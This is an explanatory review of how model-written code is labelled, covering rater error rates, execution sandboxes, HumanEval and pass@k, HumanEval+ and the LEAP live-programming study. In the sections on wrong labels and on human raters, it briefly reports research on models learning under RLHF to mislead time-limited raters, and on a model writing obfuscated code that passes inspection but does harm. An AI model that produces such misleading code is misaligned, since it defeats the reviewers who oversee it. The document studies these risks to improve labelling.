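# Running code to label it: execution environments in human feedback on model-written programs

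## How model-written code is labelled and what running it adds

Human feedback on code means asking people to judge programs that a language model has written, and using their judgements to train the model or compare it with others. A model asked to "write a function that finds the median of a list" may return code that works or code that only looks as if it works. A recorded judgement of the code is called a label, such as "correct", a score, or "A is better than B". The person who gives the label is called a rater, and may be a paid contractor, a volunteer or a participant in a study.

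Raters can read the program, run it, or do both. Running it requires an execution environment, which is the software that runs the program, together with the language, libraries, files and inputs it needs. The environment returns an execution result, which may be printed output, an error message, a screenshot or a working web page. Since nobody has checked the code beforehand, a careful operator runs it in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the surrounding machine and network, so that a program that deletes files does no damage outside it.

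### From prompt to label to model

Developers use these labels mainly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. The model writes several responses to a prompt, or request, and raters rank them. If several raters have judged the same response, the developers also have to combine their verdicts. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes this as a separate step in the pipeline.

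*ACECode* (2024), a paper on training models to write correct and efficient programs, describes the steps that follow ranking. The developers turn the rankings into pairs of preferred and less preferred responses, then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how people would rate a new output. The original model then answers more prompts. The reward model gives each answer a single score, without anyone reviewing the answer, and training shifts the original model towards higher-scoring answers. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train directly on the pairs, but they depend on the same labels.

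Votes can also rank models against each other. Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *BIGCODEARENA*, describe a public website where a visitor types a programming request, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for A, for B, for a tie or for "both bad". To turn votes into a ranking they use the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired contests. It gives each model i a strength β_i and sets the probability that model i beats model j at

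p(i beats j) = e^(β_i) / (e^(β_i) + e^(β_j)).

Two models of equal strength each win half the time, and a model stronger by 1 wins about 73% of the time. Fitting the formula means finding the strengths that make the observed votes most probable.

All of these votes are preference labels. They record which of two responses is better, so a preference label can be sound even when both programs are broken. A correctness label records whether one program does what the request asked, a property that researchers call functional correctness. They usually estimate it with unit tests. A unit test is a small program that runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. The tests used to decide whether a program counts as correct make up its test suite. Functional correctness was the most frequently studied measure of quality in the research that *Factors Influencing the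 Quality of AI-Generated Code* (2026) reviewed.

A correctness label is a false positive when a rater marks an incorrect program correct, and a false negative when a rater marks a correct program incorrect.

### Reading code means simulating it

Suppose that a model answers the request for a median with this Python function:

```python
def median(numbers):
    ordered = sorted(numbers)
    return ordered[len(ordered) // 2]
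```

The function sorts the list and returns the element in the middle, which is how most people would describe a median. (Python counts positions from 0, and `//` divides and rounds down.) Given [5, 1, 3], it sorts to [1, 3, 5], takes position 1 and correctly returns 3. But [1, 2, 3, 4] has no single middle element, so its median is the average of 2 and 3, which is 2.5. The function instead takes position 2 and returns 3.

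Running the function on [1, 2, 3, 4] shows the rater that it returns 3 instead of the median, 2.5. Without running it, the rater has to think of a list of even length, work out which position the last line selects, and notice that the result is not the median. A unit test makes the same check in one line: `assert median([1, 2, 3, 4]) == 2.5`.

Zhuo and colleagues cite three studies for their claim that people often misjudge correctness without running the code, but the support is more indirect than the claim suggests. Détienne and Soloway (1990), in *An empirically-derived control structure for the process of program understanding*, found that when a program fails to match programmers' expectations, they turn to other strategies, including concrete simulation, or tracing the program step by step. This finding is about how programmers read code and gives no error rate for labels, but it suggests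 why the median function is easy to misjudge. The function looks like what the reader expects, so nothing prompts the reader to simulate it.

Lopez, Whalley and colleagues (2008) give numbers in *Relationships between reading, tracing and writing skills in introductory programming*, but for beginners tracing code in an exam. After one semester of Java, 38 students earned on average 77% of the marks for tracing code without loops, 48% for code with loops, and 32% for a loop that contained an "if". In the remaining citation, *Evaluating How Novices Utilize Debuggers and Code Execution to Understand Code* by Hassan, Zeng and Zilles (2024), every student had some tool for running code, so the trial has no group that only read it.

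In *What Makes Code Hard to Understand?*, Hansen, Goldstone and Lumsdaine (2013) asked 162 people with some Python experience to predict the exact output of programs of up to 24 lines. Of 1,602 answers, 1,007 (63%) matched exactly, and some of the others had the right numbers in the wrong format. One program printed two messages inside a loop. When the researchers put two blank lines between the print statements, which makes no difference to Python, the share of answers that wrongly placed the second message outside the loop rose from 15% to 59%. They found no significant effect of experience on this mistake.

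A rater who mispredicts a program's output could still notice that the program is wrong, but *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (Zi, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how a wrong prediction can lead to a wrong label. Its 32 students, who had finished a single programming course, first read a description of a task and predicted what a correct function should return for three inputs. Then they read model-written code for the task and predicted what that code would return. They got all three predictions right in 95 of 160 attempts from the description, but in only 52 from the code. Half of the programs were wrong, and the students did worse on those. Although the researchers had reminded them that the code might contain bugs, 29 of the 32 students at least once gave the same answer for the code as for the description when the code did something else. A rater who does this has judged the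 intended program instead of the one on the screen, and will label the faulty code correct.

Beginners are not typical raters. For *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) recruited 86 Python programmers from a range of professions to judge assertions, which are single statements that raise an error if a condition does not hold. The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, no better than chance, and reported about the same confidence in both cases, roughly 4 out of 5. One example in the paper concerns a function that reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a threshold. The model-written assertion should skip only the comparison of an element with itself, but it skips every pair of equal values. Running it once on the list [2, 2] with a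 threshold of 1 would expose the fault, because the assertion raises an error even though the function correctly returns "true".

Models tend to explain their code as they deliver it, but in the same experiment, plain-English explanations did not improve accuracy overall. Poor explanations lowered accuracy compared with good ones, and raised confidence from 3.99 to 4.25 out of 5 compared with no explanation. An assertion is much shorter than a program, so the 49% doesn't estimate how raters do on whole programs, but it does show that people with professional experience can still make the error.

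Using a judge model, a language model that labels another model's output, to read the code doesn't help much either. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), judge models overestimated the correctness of model-written code and underestimated that of human-written code. When they rejected correct programs, the second most common reason, at 19%, was that they misunderstood a statement in the code.

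### What wrong labels do

The damage depends on more than how careful the raters are. In a hypothetical example, 40 of 100 programs are wrong, and raters accept 90% of the correct ones.

| | Raters accept 30% of wrong programs | Raters accept 10% of wrong programs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs labelled correct | 54 | 54 |
| Wrong programs labelled correct | 12 | 4 |
| All programs labelled correct | 66 | 58 |
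| Share of these that are wrong | 18% | 7% |

In both columns the raters also reject 6 correct programs, the false negatives. In general, if w is the share of programs that are wrong, f the share of wrong programs that raters accept and a the share of correct programs that they accept, then the share of accepted programs that are wrong is

w·f / (w·f + (1 − w)·a).

The formula shows that the same raters, working just as carefully, produce worse labels on harder tasks. If 80 of the 100 programs are wrong, and raters still accept 30% of the wrong ones and 90% of the correct ones, they accept 24 wrong programs and 18 correct ones, so most of the programs they label correct are wrong.

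Rater errors also distort comparisons between models. Suppose two models each write 100 programs, 60 of them correct, and raters accept 90% of the correct programs from each. They also accept 30% of the first model's wrong programs, because its mistakes are hard to spot, but only 10% of the second's. The first model then gets 66 "correct" labels and the second gets 58. This eight-point lead comes entirely from the first model's mistakes being harder to spot, so collecting more votes would not remove it.

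*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) separates three easily confused quantities: whether the output is correct, how people with limited time rate it, and the automatic score that replaces their ratings during training. The automatic score inherits the weaknesses of the human ratings. If the 12 wrong programs in the table share a feature that makes them easy to accept, such as tidy comments or a familiar structure, a reward model can learn to score that feature highly, and training will then lead the model to produce it more often.

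### Three roles for an execution environment

An environment can show a rater what the code does and leave the label to the rater's judgement. On BigCodeArena, voters see the running web page, game or printed output of both programs next to the code. They can click through the result and edit the code before they vote. The hope is that a rater who has watched the function return 3 will no longer accept it, which would lower f in the formula.

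An environment can also assign the label itself. It runs the test suite and counts the program as correct if it passes every test. OpenAI's HumanEval uses this method to compute the score known as pass@k. The result can also be used directly in training. *ACECode* computes its reward for correctness and efficiency by executing the program, so it needs neither human rankings nor a reward model trained on them. People still exercise judgement in choosing the tests.

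The remaining role of execution is to supply the reference against which researchers check raters. To say that a rater accepted a wrong program, researchers need another way of knowing it was wrong. Wen and colleagues took programming problems that came with an average of 34 unit tests, written by people who had no time limit, and counted a program as correct if it passed them all. The human evaluation error rate is the share of labels that disagree with the tests, and the false positive rate is the share of failing programs that raters called correct. Their raters could also run the code, so one experiment can use execution in two roles. These error rates are only as accurate as the tests, because a rater who finds a bug the tests miss is counted as mistaken.

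### What a run leaves open

Running code tests it only on the inputs that somebody tries. The median function above is correct for every list of odd length, and also for lists such as [1, 2, 2, 5], where the two middle values are equal. A rater who tries only [5, 1, 3] and [7, 8, 9] will see two correct answers and miss the bug.

Hassan and Zilles (2022), in *On Students' Ability to Resolve their own Tracing Errors through Code Execution*, found the same problem in students' understanding of code. Students worked out an output by hand and then used an interpreter or a debugger, a tool that steps through a program line by line. Those who had misread the code but still reached the right output kept their misreading. Even an unexpected output did not always correct the mistake. Some students believed that a function continues after its `return` statement, and when the interpreter printed one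 value where they expected two, they blamed a different line. The analysis is based on ten interviews, which is enough to show how such errors persist but not how common they are.

In the larger trial, Hassan and colleagues randomly gave 421 students in an introductory course either plain execution or a debugger and asked them to explain what a function does. Students with execution succeeded 44.9% of the time and students with the debugger 30.1%, perhaps because those with execution tried more inputs (3.63 on average against 2.55). Execution did significantly better on two of the eight problems, one of which was a correct median function. Even with execution, students gave a wrong or inadequate explanation more than half the time.

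Execution results do not show how readable code is. Two functions may return identical values even though one is easy to change and the other is convoluted, and someone has to read them to find the difference. Zhuo and colleagues therefore let voters record separate opinions on maintainability and explainability in addition to their overall vote.

Running the code also cannot establish whether the model understood the request. Given an empty list, the median function stops with an error. The prompt did not specify whether the user wanted that or a blank value that would let a longer calculation continue. If someone asks for "the typical price" and the model writes a program that computes the mean, the program runs without error but may answer the wrong question. A test suite does specify which behavior is correct, but a person had to choose that behavior when writing the tests.

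## HumanEval: labelling programs by running unit tests

Until 2021, researchers mostly graded model-written code by how much text it shared with a reference solution known to be correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) argued in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* for running the code instead. They introduced Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public Python code from GitHub, and HumanEval, a set of programming problems with unit tests. The tests alone decided each label, without human raters. Other researchers had used the same criterion since 2019 for narrower tasks, such as turning pseudocode into code.

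### Scoring code by its resemblance to a reference

The usual score was BLEU, a measure from machine translation. It counts how many short sequences of words in a candidate text also occur in the reference, and it penalises candidates that are shorter than the reference. In code, the "words" are names, symbols and keywords.

Suppose the reference solution to the median problem averages the two middle elements with `/ 2`. A copy that uses `// 2` instead, which rounds down, has almost the same text but returns 2 rather than 2.5 for the list [1, 2, 3, 4]. The correct one-line solution `return statistics.median(numbers)` shares almost no text with the reference.

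Chen and colleagues checked whether this happens in practice by computing BLEU scores for Codex's answers to HumanEval and comparing the programs that passed the tests with those that failed. The two groups' scores overlapped heavily in the four randomly chosen problems they plotted. They report that wrong programs often scored higher than right ones, but they don't give a rate.

Other researchers found the same weakness in BLEU on different problems. *Out of the BLEU* (Evtikhiev and Sokolov, 2022) gives the example of a request to join the strings "a", "b" and "c". One model answered `set(['a','b','b'])`, which doesn't join the strings and gets one of them wrong, but it scored 48 out of 100 on BLEU. *Execution-Based Evaluation for Open-Domain Code Generation* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) found almost no difference in BLEU between passing and failing programs on problems from the programming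 forum Stack Overflow.

A later score, CodeBLEU, also compares the grammatical structure of the two programs and the way values pass from one statement to the next. *CONCUR* (Huang, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) tested it on concurrent programs, in which several threads run at once and share data. The study asked 23 models to solve 115 problems in Java and used only the structure and data-flow parts of CodeBLEU, which should reflect a program's logic best. Correct programs had a somewhat higher median score, but many wrong ones scored higher than correct ones. Zephyr 7B, which solved 3% of the problems at the first attempt, had a higher average score (0.53) than Llama 3.3 70B (0.51), which solved 50%.

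Evtikhiev and Sokolov nevertheless defend a role for text scores, which need only a reference, whereas somebody has to write tests for every new language and type of task. Pass or fail labels also don't distinguish a program that needs one small correction from a useless one. But their own results weaken this argument. When they had developers grade short Python answers, none of six text-based scores reliably showed which of two models the developers preferred unless the models were at least five points apart.

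### From a problem to a label

HumanEval has 164 problems. Each has a function's name and inputs, a docstring (a plain-English description inside the function, usually with examples), a reference solution and an average of 7.7 unit tests. Chen and colleagues had the problems written by hand because Codex had trained on much of GitHub, where solutions to existing exercises were easy to find. For example, more than ten public repositories held solutions to problems from the contest site Codeforces.

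The model receives a function's name, inputs and docstring and writes the rest. The environment then runs the function on the tests and labels it "incorrect" if any test fails.

One of the problems asks for a function that reports whether a number is prime. The paper prints eight of Codex's answers. One tries every possible divisor from 2 up to n − 1 and returns "true" if none of them divides n. That sounds right, but for n = 1 there are no divisors to try, so the function calls 1 a prime, and it received the label "incorrect". Another answer handles 1 separately and received the label "correct". Its logic, written more compactly, is:

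```python
def is_prime(n):
    if n == 1:
        return False
    return all(n % i != 0 for i in range(2, n))
```

Labelling programs with unit tests takes little human effort. The researchers drew 200 answers per problem, or 32,800 programs for one full run. In the same paper, they trained a model for the reverse task of writing docstrings for existing code. Unit tests can't check English descriptions, so the researchers graded the docstrings by hand. This took so long that they graded only 10 per problem, or 1,640 in all.

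### The pass@k score

Models choose their words partly at random, so the same model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. The score pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts passes all the tests. The obvious way to measure it is to draw k programs per problem and see whether any of them passes, but the result then depends heavily on luck. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number of programs, n, count the number c that pass, and compute

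pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

which they then average over all problems. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs that all fail. The fraction is therefore the chance that k programs picked from the pool contain no correct one.

If c = 3 of n = 10 programs pass, the formula gives a pass@1 of 1 − 7/10 = 0.30. For k = 5, there are 252 ways to choose five programs from the ten and 21 ways to choose five from the seven failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92.

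The paper proves that estimating pass@k directly from the observed success rate gives values that are too low on average. With a rate of 0.3 and k = 5, this shortcut gives 1 − (1 − 0.3)^5, or 0.83. To see the bias, suppose a model solves a problem half the time and the researchers draw two programs. Both fail a quarter of the time, so the true pass@2 is 0.75. The formula gives 0 if both fail and 1 otherwise, which averages 0.75. The shortcut gives 0, 0.75 or 1, depending on whether none, one or both pass, and averages only 0.625.

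The largest Codex model reached 28.8% at k = 1 and 72.3% at k = 100, while GPT-3, the general language model the researchers started from, solved none of the problems. The figure for k = 100 depends on using the tests to identify a working program among the hundred. A version of Codex with further training on correct functions solved 37.7% of the problems in a single attempt. When it made 100 attempts at each problem, choosing the program to which the model gave the highest average probability solved 44.5%, and choosing one that passed the tests solved 77.5%. Most of the gain from repeated attempts therefore depends on having tests to run, and a user asking for a new function usually doesn't have them.

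### Isolating untrusted code

The 32,800 programs needed a sandbox because a model can write harmful code by mistake or reproduce it from its training data. That data included code from GitHub, which is known to host malicious programs. Chen and colleagues wanted the sandbox to stop a program from changing the machine it ran on, staying there after the test, reading sensitive data or sending data out.

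The researchers ran the programs in containers, which are isolated environments that share one computer. Ordinary containers, such as Docker's, can still share parts of the host machine's system, so a malicious program might break out through them. The researchers therefore used gVisor, which gives each container an imitation of those parts to separate the program from the real machine. Firewall rules blocked all network connections in and out, except those needed to control the experiment.

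Isolation also limits which programs a test can label. A function meant to fetch a web page cannot do so behind such a firewall, and even with a connection, the page might change between runs. Wang and colleagues met this problem when they wrote 1,707 tests for 945 everyday programming requests involving 79 software libraries. They had the environment return simulated replies to web requests, and for functions with random output they checked only that the result fell within the permitted range.

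### What the paper proposed for human raters

HumanEval needs no raters, but Chen and colleagues discussed them in an appendix on alignment, by which they meant getting a model to do what its user intends. They suggested RLHF as one way to improve code models, with people judging whether programs were correct and helpful. They added that these people might benefit from automated testing tools, formal verification tools (which prove mathematically that a program meets a specification), or tools built with the code models themselves.

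The paper proposed this for later research and did not test it on raters. Raters might need such tools partly because, as the paper warns elsewhere, a highly capable model trained on user approval might write obfuscated code that looks good even on careful inspection but does something harmful.

### Programs that pass and are still wrong

A "correct" label from HumanEval means only that the program passed every included test. For example, the prime-number function above returns "true" for 0 and −5, which are not prime, because it again has no divisors to try. The original tests did not catch this error.

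Chen and colleagues knew that a wrong program can pass its tests. They cite a 2015 analysis of software that searches automatically for bug fixes, which found that most of the proposed fixes had passed weak test suites by deleting the functionality that failed. People tend to write a few tests for the mistakes they expect, and a machine-written program may make different ones.

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, measured how much the tests missed. Their tool, EvalPlus, extends a test suite in three steps:

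1. ChatGPT reads the reference solution and some existing test inputs, and writes about 30 new inputs per problem, with instructions to look for difficult cases.
2. A program makes small changes to these inputs, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list, until it has about a thousand more.
3. The environment runs both the reference solution and the model's program on every input and marks the program incorrect if their results differ.

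The researchers also wrote rules for 83 of the problems to exclude inputs that the function was never meant to handle. The resulting benchmark, HumanEval+, has 764 tests per problem on average, where they counted 9.6 in the original. (The original average in their count is higher than 7.7 because four problems check a function against the reference on over a hundred random inputs.)

For example, the extra tests caught a bug in a ChatGPT program that was supposed to return the elements two lists have in common, in sorted order. The program sorted the elements but then converted the result to a set, a Python data type that does not keep its elements in order. The elements happened to come out sorted on the original inputs, so the bug only showed up when a new test used [6, 8, 1] for both lists.

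Across 26 models, almost every score fell. The largest drops were 19.3% of the original score at k = 1 and 28.9% at k = 100. The number of programs behind these percentages can be recovered for models that wrote exactly one program per problem:

| Model | Passed the original tests | Passed HumanEval+ | Failed HumanEval+ | Share of these that had passed the original tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 145 of 164 | 125 | 39 | 20 (51%) |
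| ChatGPT | 120 of 164 | 104 | 60 | 16 (27%) |
| CodeGen 16B | 54 of 164 | 44 | 120 | 10 (8%) |

The last column corresponds to f, the share of wrong programs that get accepted, which the first section defined for human raters. The original tests accepted half of GPT-4's wrong programs but only a twelfth of CodeGen's, probably because weak models mostly write programs that fail on ordinary inputs, while a strong model's remaining mistakes involve unusual ones. The same test suite therefore becomes less reliable as models improve.

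The researchers also report that the new tests changed the ranking of models, but the evidence for this is weaker. WizardCoder-CodeLlama tied with ChatGPT on the original tests and beat it on HumanEval+ by 64.6% to 63.4%, a difference of two problems. When the researchers sampled many programs per problem instead of one, ChatGPT was ahead on both suites. Phind-CodeLlama overtook ChatGPT by a wider margin, moving from three problems behind to six ahead.

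Adding tests at random would not have been enough to produce these drops. A reduced suite kept only 16 tests per problem, chosen so that together they caught the same wrong programs from other models and the same deliberately planted bugs as the full suite. GPT-4 scored 78.0% on the reduced suite, compared with 76.2% on the full suite and 88.4% on the original tests.

Reference solutions can be wrong too. Liu and colleagues found defects in 18 of HumanEval's 164, and ten of those computed the wrong result. One, which checks whether a date is valid, should have rejected day 31 only in months with 30 days. Because of a missing pair of brackets, it rejected day 31 in every month, including 31 December 1999. None of the original tests used a valid date on the 31st. If one had, with the expected answer copied from the reference, every correct program would have failed it. The researchers rewrote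 all the reference solutions before using them to check anything else.

For concurrent programs, even a large test suite is a weak check, because the result may depend on which thread runs first. A program can pass a test a hundred times and fail on the next run. Huang and colleagues therefore used a model checker, a tool that explores the possible orders of execution up to a set limit and looks for faults such as threads that wait for each other forever. They then inspected 115 of the 829 programs that had passed and found that nine were wrong. In one, the threads were supposed to share an object, but each made its own copy. The checker found no fault because the threads never interacted, and it could not detect that they were supposed to.

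### HumanEval in 2026

HumanEval no longer separates strong models from each other. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, a review of 628 studies on the quality of model-written code, Kadam (2026) describes it as saturated and says that the strongest models score close to the maximum even on HumanEval+. Kadam treats HumanEval+ as a link to earlier research rather than a current measure of ability. Researchers still use it, however. For example, *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), a study of how prompt wording affects the resulting code, scores its programs by pass@1 on HumanEval+.

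The other problem is contamination, where the test problems enter the models' training data. Writing new problems by hand protected HumanEval in 2021, but OpenAI then published them. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways this happens: developers collect the benchmark's own files from the web, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the solutions, and some deliberately add benchmark problems to raise their scores. Evtikhiev and Sokolov had already seen contamination in 2022 with another public set of problems, based on a card game. Codex reproduced the reference solutions, so they left it out of that comparison.

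Contamination does not make the individual label wrong, since a memorised program may well be correct and pass the tests for that reason. But it makes the pass rate a poor measure of how the model would do on a problem it has not seen.

Kadam found a sign of this when testing ten techniques for improving code quality. On the two models that did best without them, almost every technique lowered the HumanEval+ score, in one case by almost ten percentage points. On programming contests held after the models' training ended, none of the techniques clearly changed correctness. Someone who looked only at HumanEval+ would have concluded that the techniques break working code.

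## The LEAP study: making program behaviour easier to see

HumanEval doesn't need raters because it comes with tests. Most requests to a model don't, so a person has to decide whether the answer is right. Running the code helps, but an ordinary run shows only what the program prints. To see what happened during the run, the person has to choose a value, add a line that prints it, run the program again and match the output to the code that produced it.

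Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, tested whether live programming helps people judge model-written code more accurately. Their tool, LEAP, combines an AI assistant with an editor that reruns the program after every change and shows the values of its variables beside the code. Both groups in the experiment could run the code, so the experiment compares easy inspection with more laborious inspection. It cannot show how much either one improves on reading the code alone.

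### How the experiment worked

The 17 participants were 15 students and two professional engineers, and seven of them had never used an AI assistant. LEAP showed them five suggestions in a side panel, with a "Preview" button that inserted a suggestion into the editor. Eight participants then saw boxes next to the code showing the values at each line. The other nine used the same editor without the boxes, so they pressed a "Run" button to see the program's output and could add print statements to see more.

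Everyone did two tasks with fixed suggestions, so they all judged the same programs. They had ten minutes per task. In the Bigram task, the program had to find the most frequent pair of neighbouring letters in a string, with ties going to the pair that comes first in the alphabet. None of the five suggestions was correct. In the Pandas task, named after a Python library for data tables, the program had to compute statistics about dogs in three size categories, replacing each missing value with the average for its category. Two of the five suggestions were correct.

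The researchers then compared whether each participant believed the code was correct with whether it was. They called it over-reliance when someone submitted wrong code without noticing the error, which in labelling terms is a false positive. Running out of time before reaching a judgement counted as under-reliance. This would leave a labelling project with no usable label, but it is not a false negative, because the participant has not rejected the code. Participants who had correctly identified a bug but ran out of time while fixing it counted as successful.

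### Finding the tie

The following function, a made-up example, has the kind of fault that participants had to find in the Bigram task:

```python
def dominant_bigram(text):
    # Resolves ties alphabetically
    counts = {}
    for i in range(len(text) - 1):
        pair = text[i:i+2]
        counts[pair] = counts.get(pair, 0) + 1
    best = None
    for pair in counts:
        if best is None or counts[pair] >= counts[best]:
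            best = pair
    return best
```

The first loop counts the pairs and the second keeps the one with the highest count. Because of the `>=`, a later pair replaces an earlier one with the same count, whatever the alphabet says. For the string "agagtctc" the function returns "tc". That is a plausible answer, since "tc" does occur twice, and nothing in the output shows that "ag" occurs twice as well and should have won. A live display shows the value of `counts` after the first loop:

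`{'ag': 2, 'ga': 1, 'gt': 1, 'tc': 2, 'ct': 1}`

The two 2s make the tie visible, so the reader can ask which pair the function picks. The counts also reveal the tie when the final answer happens to be right, and someone checking only the output would miss the problem. With `>` in place of `>=`, for example, the function would return "ag" for this string, but only because "ag" comes first in the text, and it would still fail on "tctcagag".

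The string the researchers supplied was hard to check at a glance. All eight people with live values found the fault, five by noticing equal counts among the intermediate values and three by reading the code or trying their own inputs. In the button group, one person wrote the program from scratch. Of the other eight, five found the fault, but only one did so from intermediate values.

The remaining three accepted wrong code. One never ran it. The other two ran a single suggestion on the supplied string and did not notice the tie, or that other suggestions gave different answers. One of these two had chosen a suggestion partly for its comments, which began with the claim that it resolved ties alphabetically, although the code did not. Poor explanations also lowered accuracy in the assertion experiment described earlier. When Kaufman and colleagues asked ten developers to think aloud, the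 developers often compared the parts of an assertion directly with the documentation, which may explain the lower accuracy. A comment that repeats the request will always pass that kind of comparison, even if the code is wrong.

### What the live display changed

| | Live values (8 people) | Run button (9 people) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigram: accepted wrong code | 0 | 3 | .206 |
| Pandas: ran out of time before judging | 0 | 3 | .206 |
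| Bigram: median share of time in the suggestion panel | 25% | 37% | .14 |
| Pandas: median share of time in the suggestion panel | 14% | 30% | .02 |

All six failures, three on each task, were in the button group, but the difference was not significant on either task. If the display made no difference, three failures assigned at random would all land in the button group 12% of the time and all in the live group 8% of the time. The researchers used Fisher's exact test, which adds these two probabilities and gives p = .206. Having all three failures in the button group was the most favourable result for live values possible with 17 people and three failures, so the experiment was too small to settle whether live values reduce failures.

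One participant failed both tasks, so the six failures came from five people. Five of the nine participants with the button failed at least once, compared with none of the eight with live values. The same test, applied to people instead of tasks, gives p of about .03. But Ferdowsi and colleagues don't report this comparison, and choosing a comparison after seeing the results makes a low p-value more likely.

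The three timeouts on Pandas show more directly how the effort of inspection gets in the way. All three participants wanted to use runtime values, but used up their ten minutes trying to get at them. One ran several suggestions without adding print statements, and only one suggestion happened to print its result. Another added a print statement to every suggestion, had to edit and rerun each one, and lost track of which had looked promising. The third printed pieces of several suggestions in order to combine them.

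Time in the suggestion panel, which the researchers used as a proxy for reading time, fell significantly only on Pandas. On that task, live values also significantly improved four of the five workload measures: people reported less mental demand, effort and frustration, and felt more successful. Everyone with live values reported less frustration than anyone with the button. On Bigram, workload did not fall. Ferdowsi and colleagues suggest that debugging took most of the effort there, since everyone in the live group debugged the code but only two-thirds of the button group did, and accepting a wrong program takes less work than debugging it.

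Live values did not make people significantly faster or more confident. On Bigram, the median participant in the button group "strongly agreed" that their code was correct on the inputs they had seen, while the median participant in the live group "agreed". The difference was not significant (p = .097), but it does not support using a rater's confidence as a sign of a good label.

### What this means for a labelling interface

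A labelling interface could show runtime values beside each response, so that raters can compare two programs without editing and rerunning them. Raters would probably benefit more than the participants did on Bigram, because they only have to find the fault, not repair it. The experiment did not test this, since its participants were trying to finish a program and were not asked for labels or preferences.

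A live display, like an ordinary run, reveals a fault only if the input triggers it. The display exposed the Bigram fault because the researchers had supplied a string with a tie in it. Whoever prepares a labelling task, or the rater, still has to choose an input that tests each condition of the request.

Some programs show their behaviour in the finished output. In one of the later, more open-ended tasks, participants drew a chart, and the two groups spent almost the same share of their time in the suggestion panel (8.1% and 8.7%). Ferdowsi and colleagues explain that participants could see the effect of each line in the chart. The same may be true of many web pages and games, which are common on voting platforms such as BigCodeArena. Ten of the 17 participants also said they preferred short or readable suggestions on Bigram, and live values do not help people judge length or readability.

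A live display reruns the program after every edit, so it needs a sandbox even more than a "Run" button does. *ShellVis* (Horowitz and Heer, 2026) provides one for shell scripts, which are lists of system commands that often move, rename or delete files. It runs each version of a script on a simulated layer over the real files, so every run starts from the same state and mistakes don't damage those files. It doesn't protect network connections or other programs. All seven people who tried it found the feedback helpful, but there was no comparison group, and the researchers did not allow AI assistants. Some participants also noticed that they could miss errors in loops, because the display showed only one pass at a time, with a slider to move between passes.

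### Later studies of cheaper inspection

Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, also made checking easier, by having a tool propose the tests. Fifteen programmers each did three tasks, finding the one correct program among five in each. They could always copy the code into their own editor and run it. With no further help, they succeeded 40% of the time. In another condition, the tool first showed them two model-written tests to mark as right or wrong, then removed the programs inconsistent with their answers. Success rose to 84% (p = .001), and reported workload fell from 45 to 28 out of 100.

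Part of this gain came from having fewer programs to choose from, and the researchers had picked tests that caught at least one of the wrong programs. But the failures without the tool resemble those in the LEAP study. On one task, one person ran nothing, and two others could run the code but did not know which inputs would expose the bug, so the tests they wrote missed it.

When the tool gave only the input and people had to supply the expected output, the success rate was 64%, not significantly better than with no help. In one test, the input was the list [1, 2, 4, 6] and the correct output was the smallest missing number, starting from 0. Everyone who saw the proposed answer, 0, accepted it. Half of those who had to supply the answer said 3, and the tool then discarded the correct program. Time-limited raters who write their own tests could also reject a correct program because they got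 the expected output wrong.

Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect of display alone in *From Watching to Steering*. They gave 20 people ten multiple-choice questions about what a coding agent, a model that edits files and runs commands over many steps, had done and where it had gone wrong. Each person answered half the questions from the agent's ordinary text log and half from a diagram of its steps. They got 95% right in an average of 44 seconds with the diagram, and 76% in 100 seconds with the log. Both differences were significant. This supports the idea that presentation matters even when people could find the answer either way, but the questions were about the agent's steps, not whether the finished program was correct.

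### When running the code is routine

None of these experiments repeats the comparison between live values and a run button. Newer and larger studies instead record how programmers check model-written code in their own work, where running it is usually easy. They also find that running the code is popular, but their results on what it achieves are less encouraging.

*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 116 developers in Bangladesh. 73% said they checked AI-written code by running it and looking at the output, while 27% used unit tests. All but one had at some point accepted code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug, though this is not an error rate, since it covers everything they had ever accepted. The bugs they described show what a quick run misses. In one case, a fix had silently switched off the checks on user input, but the program still worked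 for anyone who entered sensible data.

The same survey makes the fall in reading time that Ferdowsi and colleagues observed harder to interpret. Developers who read generated code more carefully reported accepting buggy code less often, with a rank correlation of −0.53 on a scale from −1 to 1. Careful readers may also be more experienced or test more, so their reading may not be the cause. The two results are also compatible, because LEAP's boxes kept people looking at the code. One participant with live values described going through a suggestion "line by line to see what is going on". A developer who only clicks through the finished program has no such reason to look at the code. One of the 14 developers whom Latif and colleagues observed worked mostly in this way and afterwards could not locate a small bug.

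People also run code instead of reading it when they know the subject least. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), two of whom had also worked on LEAP, observed 13 experienced developers using coding agents. The nine working on familiar tasks all carefully reviewed every change. Three others, on unfamiliar tasks, watched the program's output and the agent's decisions but did not necessarily review the code. LEAP's participants had likewise turned to runtime values sooner on Pandas, a library many of them did not know. This puts a rater in a weak position, because someone who doesn't know the field may not recognise a wrong result.

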